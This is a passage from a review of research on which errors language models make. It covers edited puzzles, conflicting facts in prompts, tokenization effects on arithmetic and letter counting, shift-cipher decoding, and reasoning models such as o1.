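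The models may have treated the edits as typing errors and answered the question the user seemed to have meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a statement that the problem was correct and an instruction to follow its literal meaning. This raised o1's score from 30% to 41%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 23% to 26%. It also lowered some models' scores on the original problems, including Gemini 2.0 Pro's, which fell from 82% to 44%. Models often became too strict about wording, for example by not judging whether a game was fair because the question did not define fairness. Correcting supposed typing errors may therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

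Models did even worse on edited problems with no solution. DeepSeek-R1 identified 3% of these as unsolvable, and o1 identified 14%. GPT-4.5, which does not use a long chain of thought, improved from 13% to 58% when the prompt included the instruction to read literally and an example of another unsolvable problem. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11% with the same prompt.

### Altered pictures

The same thing happens with images. Yan and colleagues also tested models on 57 images, many of them famous optical illusions, with questions about the original and an altered version. GPT-4.5 answered 91% of the original questions correctly and 18% of the altered ones, while o1 scored 90% and 19%. Many of these questions may have had only two possible answers, as in the published example, where guessing would be right half the time. If so, scores this far below 50% would mean the models were consistently choosing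 the answer that fitted the familiar illusion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on the originals (63%) but better on the altered questions (38%). According to Yan and colleagues, the OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the well-known effect an image illustrated. That helped with standard images and questions, but it may have led the models to overlook the changes.

Similar errors occur in counting. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed models pictures of familiar things with a detail added, such as an animal with an extra leg or a sports logo with an extra stripe. The models usually gave the normal number.

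### When supplied facts contradict learned ones

The tests so far involve a model's habits in solving problems. A model may also have learned a fact that contradicts the prompt. In the logic task in the first table, models were less accurate when more of the premises were false in the real world, even though whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether they are true.

This matters in practice because people use language models to answer questions about their own data, which may be more recent than the training text or different from it. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested this with a football database of players, clubs and countries. They made a copy and changed some facts in it, such as the capitals of countries and the stadiums of clubs. In the prompt, they told models to use only the tables provided.

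The 214 pairs of questions came in three levels. The first required looking up a value in one table, and the second required following a link between tables, for example from a player to a country. The third also required steps such as counting, comparing or finding the latest transfer before a date. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell with the changed facts.

| Model | Single table | Linked tables | Several steps |
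|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −1.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6 | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |

These four models could all read a single value correctly even when it contradicted a well-known fact, but they did worse when they had to combine values. Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on facts learned in training as the reasoning gets harder. GPT-5.4-Mini's results fit that conclusion, but for six of the ten models, the drop was largest for linked tables and smaller at the third level. One reason could be that many third-level questions depend on transfer records, which Wang and Liu did not change.

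The numbers of questions are also small. The 6.3 and 5.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correspond to five and four questions. The researchers also didn't ask the questions without the tables, so they don't know which facts each model had learned. But they did read the explanations for answers that changed, and found that many models justified their answers with real-world facts. These explanations are better evidence than the scores alone that learned facts caused some of the errors.

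Models may also have to combine a supplied fact with a learned one. To say where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy, a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, the latter as a reasoning model, on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that required such combinations.

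When the prompt stated information the models had already learned, they were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they were right 60 to 75% of the time on questions such as whether rain improves his health. When it contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than chance. Irrelevant statements almost never affected GPT-5's answers, so extra text alone does not explain its errors. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but hardly improved its accuracy on contradictions.

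Some of the questions are debatable, however. In one, the prompt states that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the model must say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, because deserts suit cacti. But someone who accepted the premise could still object that so much rain would kill the cacti. Yamin and colleagues also point out that post-training often rewards a model for sticking to known facts, which could make it less likely to accept a false premise. The low scores may therefore have causes other than how often facts appear in the pretraining text.

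### Would people do worse too?

People also make mistakes when a familiar task changes. Most would add more slowly in base 9, and brain teasers work because readers expect the usual question. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that changing the names would not affect a pupil who really understood the mathematics, but they did not test any pupils. Wu and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people might do worse under time pressure but could adapt if they had enough time.

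In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees "abcd" change to "abce" and has to change "ijkl" in the same way. The usual answer is "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as university students on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. People still did well, but the accuracy of the GPT models fell sharply, so how hard people found the problems would have been a poor guide to the models' errors.

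Webb and colleagues replied that the changed problems test counting as well as analogy. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to locate a letter's position in a list, and language models are often bad at counting positions. In their tests, GPT-4 solved the changed problems about as well as people did when it could write and run code to do the counting. This is a good reason to doubt that the models lacked the ability to see the analogy. The errors are still just as predictable, since a model without a code tool does much worse than people when the alphabet changes.

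Extra instructions could also explain part of a drop in accuracy. A changed task usually comes with a rule the model must keep applying while it solves the problem, and a comprehension check with a single easy question doesn't test whether it can do this. Długosz and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Llama 3 8B to answer word problems in an unfamiliar format. Its accuracy fell sharply, and it often gave no answer.

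In the card game SET, players look for three cards on which each feature, such as colour or number, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Wu and colleagues changed one rule so that exactly two of the cards had to have the same number. GPT-4's accuracy at finding the third card of a set fell from 100% under the usual rules to 61% under the changed ones. Both prompts explained the rules in full, which partly controls for differences in the instructions. The changed prompt contained one extra exception, but this small addition to an already long explanation is unlikely to account for the whole drop.

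### What a drop in accuracy shows

A drop in accuracy shows that a model's success depends partly on features of the familiar version, but the model may still have a general procedure. GPT-4 got 39% of the base-9 sums right, which would be almost impossible by guessing. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it got 88% right, compared with 99.9% in base 10. So few examples could hardly have taught it addition from nothing, so it probably already had most of what it needed. In the chess task, however, GPT-4 scored 53.6% where guessing would score 50%, so it may have had no usable method for the changed starting position.

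Accuracy alone also doesn't reveal why a model fails. Let m be the share of problems on which a model follows its habit from the familiar version, and g the chance that its general procedure gives the right answer when the model uses it. Assume that the habit always works on the familiar version and never on the changed one. Then

accuracy on the familiar version = m + (1 − m)g

accuracy on the changed version = (1 − m)g

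and the difference between them is m. With GPT-4's results in base 10 and base 9, m is 0.982 − 0.386, or about 0.60, and g is 0.386/0.404, or about 0.96. On these assumptions, GPT-4 had a very reliable general procedure but used it on only 40% of the sums. But the same scores would also result if GPT-4 noticed the change every time and used a general procedure that worked only 39% of the time.

These explanations call for different remedies. A model that falls back on a habit may need only a clearer prompt, while a model with an unreliable procedure needs more training or a tool. The wrong answers can help distinguish the two. If GPT-4 was falling back on base 10, nearly all of its wrong answers should be the base-10 sums, such as 62 for 27 + 35, whereas an unreliable general procedure should produce more varied errors.

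Like the effect of output probability, a drop on changed tasks may disappear on easy items and return on harder ones. GPT-5.4-Mini's results fit this pattern, since changed facts had no effect on single lookups but lowered its score by 19 points on questions with several steps.

When a model is given an edited version of a familiar problem, we can sometimes predict which wrong answer it will give, namely the solution to the original. A general estimate of difficulty can't tell us this. But the model may also answer correctly or make a different error. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the edited seating problem 20 times. It was wrong in half of the attempts, but only about three of the ten errors came from treating the problem as the original one.

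## Which errors come from splitting text into tokens?

A model's tokenizer is often easier to examine than its training data. For example, anyone can look up how GPT-4's tokenizer splits a word. If a question depends on something the split hides, such as a word's letters, there is reason to expect errors people would not make.

### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes as a text compression method. The algorithm starts with single characters as its tokens. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a body of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

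Suppose the text consists of "the" six times, "then" three times and "hen" twice.

| Merges so far | the (6) | then (3) | hen (2) | Counts of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | t h e | t h e n | h e n | h+e 11, t+h 9, e+n 5 |
| he | t he | t he n | he n | t+he 9, he+n 5 |
| he, the | the | the n | he n | the+n 3, he+n 2 |
| he, the, then | the | then | he n | he+n 2 |

After three merges, "the" and "then" are single tokens, but the rarest word, "hen", is still split into two. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The word "ten" contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays as three tokens. Real tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and do not merge across spaces (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, *Broken Tokens?*, 2025).

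The vocabulary therefore reflects how often people write each string of text, so common words tend to become one token and rare words several. But a token does not have to be a word or a meaningful part of one. In the example, "he" became a token first, although it never occurs there as a word. Singh and Strouse describe a tokenizer that has a token for 710 but none for 711.

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). The model receives each token as a number that doesn't show its letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and must add those counts. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most language models of the time answered 2.

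The same reasoning predicts that models will make errors in spelling and rhyme, because a token doesn't show a word's letters or sound. It also predicts errors in long sums if the tokenizer groups digits awkwardly, and in languages that have few tokens in the vocabulary.

### Sums that do not line up

People who add long numbers by hand line up the digits from the right. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Singh and Strouse give the example of 8302080 + 3529456.

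| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

When digits are grouped from the left, the last token of each number holds only the units, but the last token of the sum holds the tens and units. Singh and Strouse could not change the tokenizer, so they put commas in the numbers to force grouping from the right. They tested the models on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight worked examples. The commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

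Other separators, such as "#" and "$", worked about as well as commas, which suggests that commas don't help simply because people often write long numbers with them. The extra computation that comes with more tokens doesn't seem to explain the benefit either, because separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help.

On a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 with the usual grouping got 94% right when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers added, but only 8% right when the sum was longer than both. In nearly all of the failures on these longer sums, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. These results imply that predicting errors only from whether the sum was longer would have given an AUROC of about 0.91, although that figure depends on the mix of problems the researchers chose.

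Zhou and colleagues measured the difficulty of addition by the number of carries, and found that accuracy fell as carries increased. Carries make addition harder for people, but Singh and Strouse found no clear relation between carries and model accuracy once they set aside problems whose answer was longer than either number being added. The decline that Zhou and colleagues found may partly reflect length, since longer sums usually involve more carries.

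Zheng and colleagues confirmed the effect without adding any characters. They used Llama 3.1 8B, whose public weights let them change the split directly. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The effect varies between models. It was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in the March version, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. Llama 2 and several other models of the time used one token per digit, so their digits could not be misaligned in this way. Asking GPT-3.5 to rewrite the problem with commas before solving it recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

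### Counting letters with the split changed

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) varied tokenization and chain of thought separately. They asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. In one condition the letters ran together, so a token usually held several of them. In another, quotation marks and commas gave each letter its own token. The model either answered at once or followed instructions to keep a running count. Each figure is the accuracy on 1,000 strings.

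| Tokens | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several letters each | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| One letter each | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

How much of the error comes from tokens depends on the model and on whether it keeps a running count. On the shorter strings, separating the letters added 21 points when the model answered directly and 51 points when it kept a running count. A model has to both identify the letters and count them, so fixing one problem helps little while the other remains. The effect was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 86.3% on the shorter strings when it kept a running count, even with the letters run together.

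Strings of a's and b's are also unlike ordinary words. A token such as "abaa" is presumably rare in training text, so a model has little chance to learn its letters. Tokenization therefore probably has less effect on real words.

Zheng and colleagues' results support this. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to count the most common letter in tokens of five to ten characters from its own vocabulary. Giving each character its own token raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. But the same change lowered its score on CUTE, a broader test of character tasks, from 68.0% to 52.7%.

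Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, found no benefit from separating the letters of 500 English words, and concluded that tokenization does not cause the counting failures. That conclusion is too strong, because these models had learned from text in its usual tokens and may have been bad at using letters in an unfamiliar form. A fair test would compare models trained from the start with different tokenizers.

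### What goes wrong with ordinary words

To find which features of words predict errors, Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. Most models made mistakes in more than half of the words, and the best, GPT-4o, made mistakes in 17%. Errors correlated most with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72), less with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30), and almost not at all with word frequency (−0.05 to 0.02).

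Fu and colleagues therefore think counting is the main problem. They also found that models did about equally badly on a letter that appeared twice whether the two copies were in the same token or in different ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because different failures could produce similar error rates. If both copies are in one token, the model must have learned that the token contains two, whereas if they are in different tokens, it has to add. The number of tokens is also a crude measure of how much the split hides the letters, because nearly all the words contain tokens of several letters.

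In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, about strings of four to ten characters and allowed them to write only the final number. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but gave the correct position of its first occurrence only 44% of the time and of its last occurrence 32%. The number of tokens was barely related to accuracy on either task. For positions, however, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. The length of that token was the best single predictor of GPT-4o's position errors, but with correlations of about −0.25, it would still mispredict many individual answers.

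Token boundaries therefore seem to matter more for finding a letter's position than for counting how often it appears. Counting errors depend more on the true count, and models usually undercount letters that appear two or three times. Fu and colleagues suggest this may be because most letters appear in a word once or not at all, so models tend to answer with those numbers. That would be an effect of output probability rather than of the tokenizer.

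### Models can spell the words they miscount

A model might fail to count the letters in a word because it has never learned which letters a token contains. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-4 scored 99.9%, misspelling only "backend" (as "beckend"). GPT-3.5 scored 99.8%, or 98.1% if answers with hyphens instead of spaces count as wrong.

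The spellings were therefore available, at least for these words. Single-token words tend to be common, so the test doesn't show that models can also spell fragments such as "ievable", which GPT-4o's tokenizer leaves at the end of "unbelievable". Models may learn spellings because the tokenizer splits related strings in different ways, according to earlier work that Uzan and Pinter cite.

A model spells a word one letter at a time, but to answer a counting question directly, it must find and count all the letters before it writes the first token of its answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that letters may be less accessible to a model that has to recover them from tokens than to one that receives them in its input. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that separate letters helped most when the model could also count them one by one.

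Letter counting may also be hard partly because it is rare in training text, but the evidence on this is thin. Fu and colleagues showed that the frequency of the word doesn't matter, but this is little evidence about how often training text illustrates letter counting. Xu and Ma tested whether models have too little experience with character-level text. They separated the letters of film reviews and found that models could still judge whether a review was positive, with only a small loss of accuracy. That task doesn't require counting, so the result doesn't rule out that letter counting is hard because it is rare.

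GPT-4o mini counted rare letters more accurately than common ones. In strings of 80 to 100 letters, when each letter was a separate token and the model kept a running count, it was right 62% of the time for z and 52% for e. McCoy and colleagues also found a small advantage for rare characters with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues speculate that common letters have more uses in text, so their representations contain more information irrelevant to counting. A forecast that models count common letters more accurately would be wrong in these tests.

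For ordinary words, then, hidden letters probably explain a modest share of the counting errors, and counting explains more.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Developers may build the tokenizer's vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but filtered out of the model's, the vocabulary will contain a token that almost never appears in the model's training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes such "glitch tokens", which can trigger unwanted behaviour. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space. Singh and Strouse cite earlier work in which such tokens led to highly unpredictable and often comical output.

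Land and Bartolo developed methods that use the tokenizer, the model's weights and test prompts to automatically find tokens that were rarely or never used in training. They found such tokens in a diverse set of models. A model learns about a token mainly when the token occurs in training, so an unused token leaves traces in the weights. Researchers can use these signs of low frequency to predict some errors that ordinary users would have no reason to expect, even without seeing the training data.

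Byte-pair encoding merges common pairs first, so the order of merges also gives a rough idea of how frequent common tokens are. Singh and Strouse used this order to check whether the frequency of number tokens affected addition, and found no strong effect.

### Unusual splits and other languages

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, the word "cat" could be one token, "c" and "at", "ca" and "t", or three single letters, if all these pieces are in the vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues tested how much models depend on the usual split by giving them randomly chosen ones instead. Across 20 tests, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, while OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%.

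These models had been post-trained. Models with only pretraining did far worse and produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat unusually split text as if it were misspelled. A pretrained model continues in the same style, as the next-token objective encourages, but post-training teaches a model to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like. Here post-training removed most of an error that one would predict from pretraining alone.

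The usual split takes more tokens to express the same meaning in some languages than in others. In an example from Fu and colleagues, GPT-3's tokenizer turns "The sun is brilliant" into four tokens and its slightly shorter Spanish translation into five. The difference can be much larger for languages that are rare in the tokenizer's text. But a model will also have had less training in those languages, so low accuracy doesn't show that the tokenizer caused the errors. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers to the same text under different splits. According to its title, models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others.

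### Writing the letters out

A chain of thought can give each letter its own token. In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of words when it answered directly, and in all of them when it reasoned first. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reports that o1-preview gave the right answer for "strawberry", although it took about 22 seconds.

Spelling a word out doesn't always prevent errors in counting its letters. In *REL* (2024), a small Llama model trained to reason wrote "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y" correctly, but listed the r's as "R-R-Y" and answered 2. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) shows chains of thought that reach a count of three r's, then express doubt about it because the word supposedly has two. In *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a model given the misspelling "strawberrry",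 which has four r's, repeatedly reverted to the normal spelling. An example in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) gives the length of "strawberry" as 8, then 9, then 10 letters.

The tokenizer can't fully explain these mistakes, because the letters were already written out. At least the second and third seem to come from a familiar answer or spelling, as with the altered puzzles in the previous section. These are single examples, though, so they don't show how often reasoning models fail. A newer model's correct answer about "strawberry" is also weak evidence that it can count letters, since so many people have discussed the question online that the answer is probably in its training text.

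A model that can run code can count letters more easily by writing a program. Xu and Ma found that models specialized in programming were no better at counting letters directly, but the Python programs these models wrote solved the tasks perfectly. A current system with a code tool should therefore make few such errors when it uses the tool. But the program counts only the letters the model gives it, so a model that corrected the misspelling "strawberrry" while copying it into the program would still get the wrong answer.

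### Models that read bytes

Another remedy is to drop the fixed vocabulary. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters directly on bytes and matched the performance of token-based models. Since an unaccented English letter is one byte, the input contains the spelling of each word. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) continues this work.

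Processing every byte separately would be slow, so the model groups bytes into patches of varying length. It bases the boundaries on entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next byte:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible next bytes. If one byte has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If 16 bytes are equally likely, it is 4 bits. Patches are long where the next byte is easy to predict, which leaves more computation for the harder parts.

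The grouping still depends on what is common in text, but the model can access the bytes inside each patch. This should help with spelling and with finding the position of a letter, and there can be no glitch tokens without a fixed vocabulary. Access to the bytes should help less with counting. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini one letter per token but didn't let it keep a running count, it still got about half of the shorter strings wrong.

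## Do these patterns persist in reasoning models?

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers to test whether a chain of thought removes the effects of probability. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B to decode single words, using a prompt that showed them how to write down one decoded letter at a time. None of these models is a reasoning model, but the experiment separates causes of error that are usually mixed together.

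All the words had seven letters and two tokens, so differences in length or tokenization could not explain the results. They were sorted into five groups by the probability GPT-2 assigned them, from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 had to decode 100 words from each group at every shift from 1 to 25. It scored zero on most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

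### Probability, memory and noise

Larger shifts should be harder if a model makes random slips. A shift of s can be undone by moving each letter back s places or forward 26 − s places, so the shorter route has min(s, 26 − s) places. Suppose a model gets each move of one place right with probability r. It then decodes a seven-letter word correctly with probability

r^(7 × min(s, 26 − s))

With r = 0.99, the predicted accuracy is 93% for shifts of 1 and 25, 43% for a shift of 12 and 40% for a shift of 13. As predicted, GPT-4's accuracy fell as shifts rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. But it jumped at 13, where slips alone would make it lowest. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorization, because 13 is the most common shift on the web.

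To measure these influences together, they fitted GPT-4's results with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ log P(input) + b₂ log P(output) + b₃ f(s) + b₄ s + b₅ min(s, 26 − s)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and f(s) is how often the shift appears in C4. Every term except input probability had a statistically significant effect. That fits McCoy and colleagues' expectation that input probability would matter least. However, nearly all enciphered words are very improbable, so input probability varies too little for a regression to show much effect.

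Some of GPT-4's errors were predictable. With shifts of 20 to 23, it often confused the two ways of decoding a letter. A shift of 20, for example, can be undone by moving the letter back 20 places or forward 6, but GPT-4 sometimes moved it back 6.

### When the answer departs from the steps

After writing the decoded letters one by one, a model only has to join them, but GPT-4 often wrote something else. The table shows how many of 100 words fell into each category.

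| Shift and type of word | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got the steps right for 16 probable and 16 improbable words, but its final answer was right for 70 of the probable words and 26 of the improbable ones. Here, output probability had its effect almost entirely when the model combined the letters into a word. Given the letters S, T, A, Z, it might write "STAY", which corrects the error if one of the steps was wrong and the answer is "STAY", but introduces one if the answer is "STAZ".

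The results for a shift of 4 are similar. The steps were right for 26 probable and 21 improbable words, and the final answers were right for 53 probable and 8 improbable words. Across all shifts, however, Prabhakar and colleagues report that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, so the table's large gains for probable words may not be typical.

GPT-4 also recovered from wrong steps more often with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, even for improbable words (19 compared with 1). The researchers suggest that for shift 13 it could also get the answer directly from the enciphered word, because that cipher was so common in its training data.

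GPT-4 had to write the letters out to benefit from the steps. When it was prompted to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about the level without any steps. Errors in the worked example made little difference. A chain of thought therefore helped GPT-4 by adding useful text for it to condition on, but its answers also depended on what it had learned about what words look like.

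### The o1-preview study

Reinforcement learning might have removed these patterns. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, the September 2024 version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They left out tasks with many examples because o1 was expensive to run.

OpenAI's o1 was more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text in all four tasks used to test the effect of output probability. The tasks were decoding shift ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping articles such as "the" with the words before them. On the ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

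*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 had scored 13% on ciphers with improbable answers and 51% on those with probable answers. The gap was therefore 45 percentage points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4. Differences in percentage points can mislead when overall accuracy differs, but the gap was also larger for o1 when measured by the odds of success. These were about 13 times as high for probable answers as for improbable ones with o1, and 7 times as high with GPT-4. For a test with equal numbers of each kind, these accuracies imply that output probability would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.77 for o1 and 0.72 for GPT-4. Training for reasoning made o1 much more accurate, but output probability remained at least as useful for predicting which messages it would get wrong.

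Task frequency seemed to affect o1 less than earlier models. McCoy and colleagues compared a common and a rare version of five tasks: decoding ciphers, encoding Pig Latin, forming acronyms, applying a linear function and sorting words. Earlier models did much worse on at least some of the rare versions, while o1 did about equally well on both versions of each task.

But many of o1's scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to show, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. On these lists, o1 did substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. For the ciphers, they varied the probability of the answers. With the most probable answers, o1 was about as accurate for a shift of 12 as for 13, but with less probable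 answers it did better on 13, the common shift.

The Bayesian argument predicts this pattern for a more competent model. But the evidence covers only two tasks, and the researchers made them harder after seeing the first results. It does not show that task frequency would affect o1 on harder versions of the other three tasks.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which probability could still influence o1. It could affect how the model writes each token, as in GPT-4's final answers. It could also affect which line of reasoning the model chooses, if the model abandons a correct line because the result looks implausible. They could not tell which of these happened because OpenAI does not show users o1's chain of thought.

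### What thinking tokens measure

OpenAI reports the number of tokens in o1's hidden chain of thought, often called thinking tokens. In all four tests of output probability, o1 tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for the rare versions of two tasks, ciphers and acronyms, although its accuracy hardly differed between versions. For acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version, which uses the first letter of each word, and 99.9% on the rare version, which uses the second.

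Two tasks can have nearly equal accuracy but very different token counts. Suppose a model recognizes every mistake it makes and tries again, up to ten attempts in all. Each attempt succeeds 90% of the time on a common task and 40% of the time on a rare one. The model will almost always solve the common task, after an average of 1.1 attempts. It will solve the rare task 99.4% of the time, after an average of 2.5 attempts, using more than twice as many tokens.

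The number of thinking tokens can show that a task is difficult even when scores are near perfect, but a longer chain of thought may have other causes. An improbable answer may take more tokens to write. A model may also need to spell out a word to find its second letter, so the extra tokens for acronyms could come from tokenization rather than the rarity of the task. The cipher comparison is less ambiguous, because text shifted by 12 looks as garbled as text shifted by 13. For the other three tasks, including Pig Latin and sorting, o1 used almost the same number of tokens on both versions.

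Long chains of thought tend to go with wrong answers. On *MathConstruct* (2025), a set of problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties, the accuracy of o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell steadily as their output grew longer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), the correlation between a Qwen3 reasoning model's token count and its accuracy ranged from −0.63 to −0.95 across four sets of problems. These correlations don't show whether the long chains came from hard problems or from mistakes on problems the model could have solved.

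*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives a clear example of the second kind. Developers quantize a model by storing its parameters with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Some quantized models reached the correct intermediate result, then wrote words like "wait" or "but" and started other lines of reasoning, sometimes without finishing. The problem had not changed, so the extra tokens came from the quantization.

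Token counts are most informative when researchers compare versions of a task with the same model and settings. Because the counts are available only after the model has answered, researchers can use them to test a training-based prediction but not to replace one.

### Reasoning models after o1

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full o1 study on a model from 2025 or 2026. Developers have long since surpassed the model it tested, so its figures can't be used to determine how large these effects are in current models. Several later studies examine some of the same questions.

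Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, tested 18 models on nine ciphers, using invented private texts such as passport details. The models had to work out each cipher from three examples. They often replaced a word with a synonym, which suggests that they had decoded part of the message and guessed the rest. The researchers then added noise to the 40 texts that were most predictable to a language model. Accuracy fell from 24% to 6% for o1-mini, and from 59% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. The noise would not have lowered the accuracy of a program that applied the cipher's rule to each letter.

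Task frequency did not predict o1's results on these ciphers well. The full version of o1 decoded 60% of messages with a shift of 13 and 79% with Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y. Atbash is presumably rarer in web text. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the shift (73%) than on Atbash (59%). The models had to identify the cipher themselves, so the two ciphers may also have differed in how easy they were to recognize. When Li and colleagues named the cipher, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by about 32 points.

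Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, came closer to separating the two kinds of frequency. They tested shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12 on English words and nonsense words. Given a simple request with no format restrictions, GPT-4o decoded all the English texts with a shift of 3 but only 68% with a shift of 9. For nonsense it scored 28% and 32%, so the advantage of the common shift disappeared. With only 25 texts of each kind, the small differences between shifts for nonsense are unreliable.

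They also tried QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with a readable chain of thought. It decoded none of the nonsense texts. Its chain of thought often flagged the answer as possibly wrong because the text was not English, and the model ran out of tokens before settling on an answer. This looks like the second mechanism that McCoy and colleagues proposed, in which a model rejects correct reasoning because the result is implausible.

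DeepSeek-R1's output also expressed doubt about a correct answer that was nonsense, but it gave that answer in the end. When Musawi and Lu asked it to encode the same words, it failed in all five attempts. Its steps were sometimes right, much as GPT-4's were when it joined the letters. They could test DeepSeek-R1 on only one message because its server was unstable, so its errors show a possible problem but not how common it is.

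In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, a much larger study of recent models, Dai and Fan (2026) tested counting by giving 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. They measured the length up to which each model gave the exact count more than half the time. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond its limit, a model's accuracy collapsed over a narrow range of lengths.

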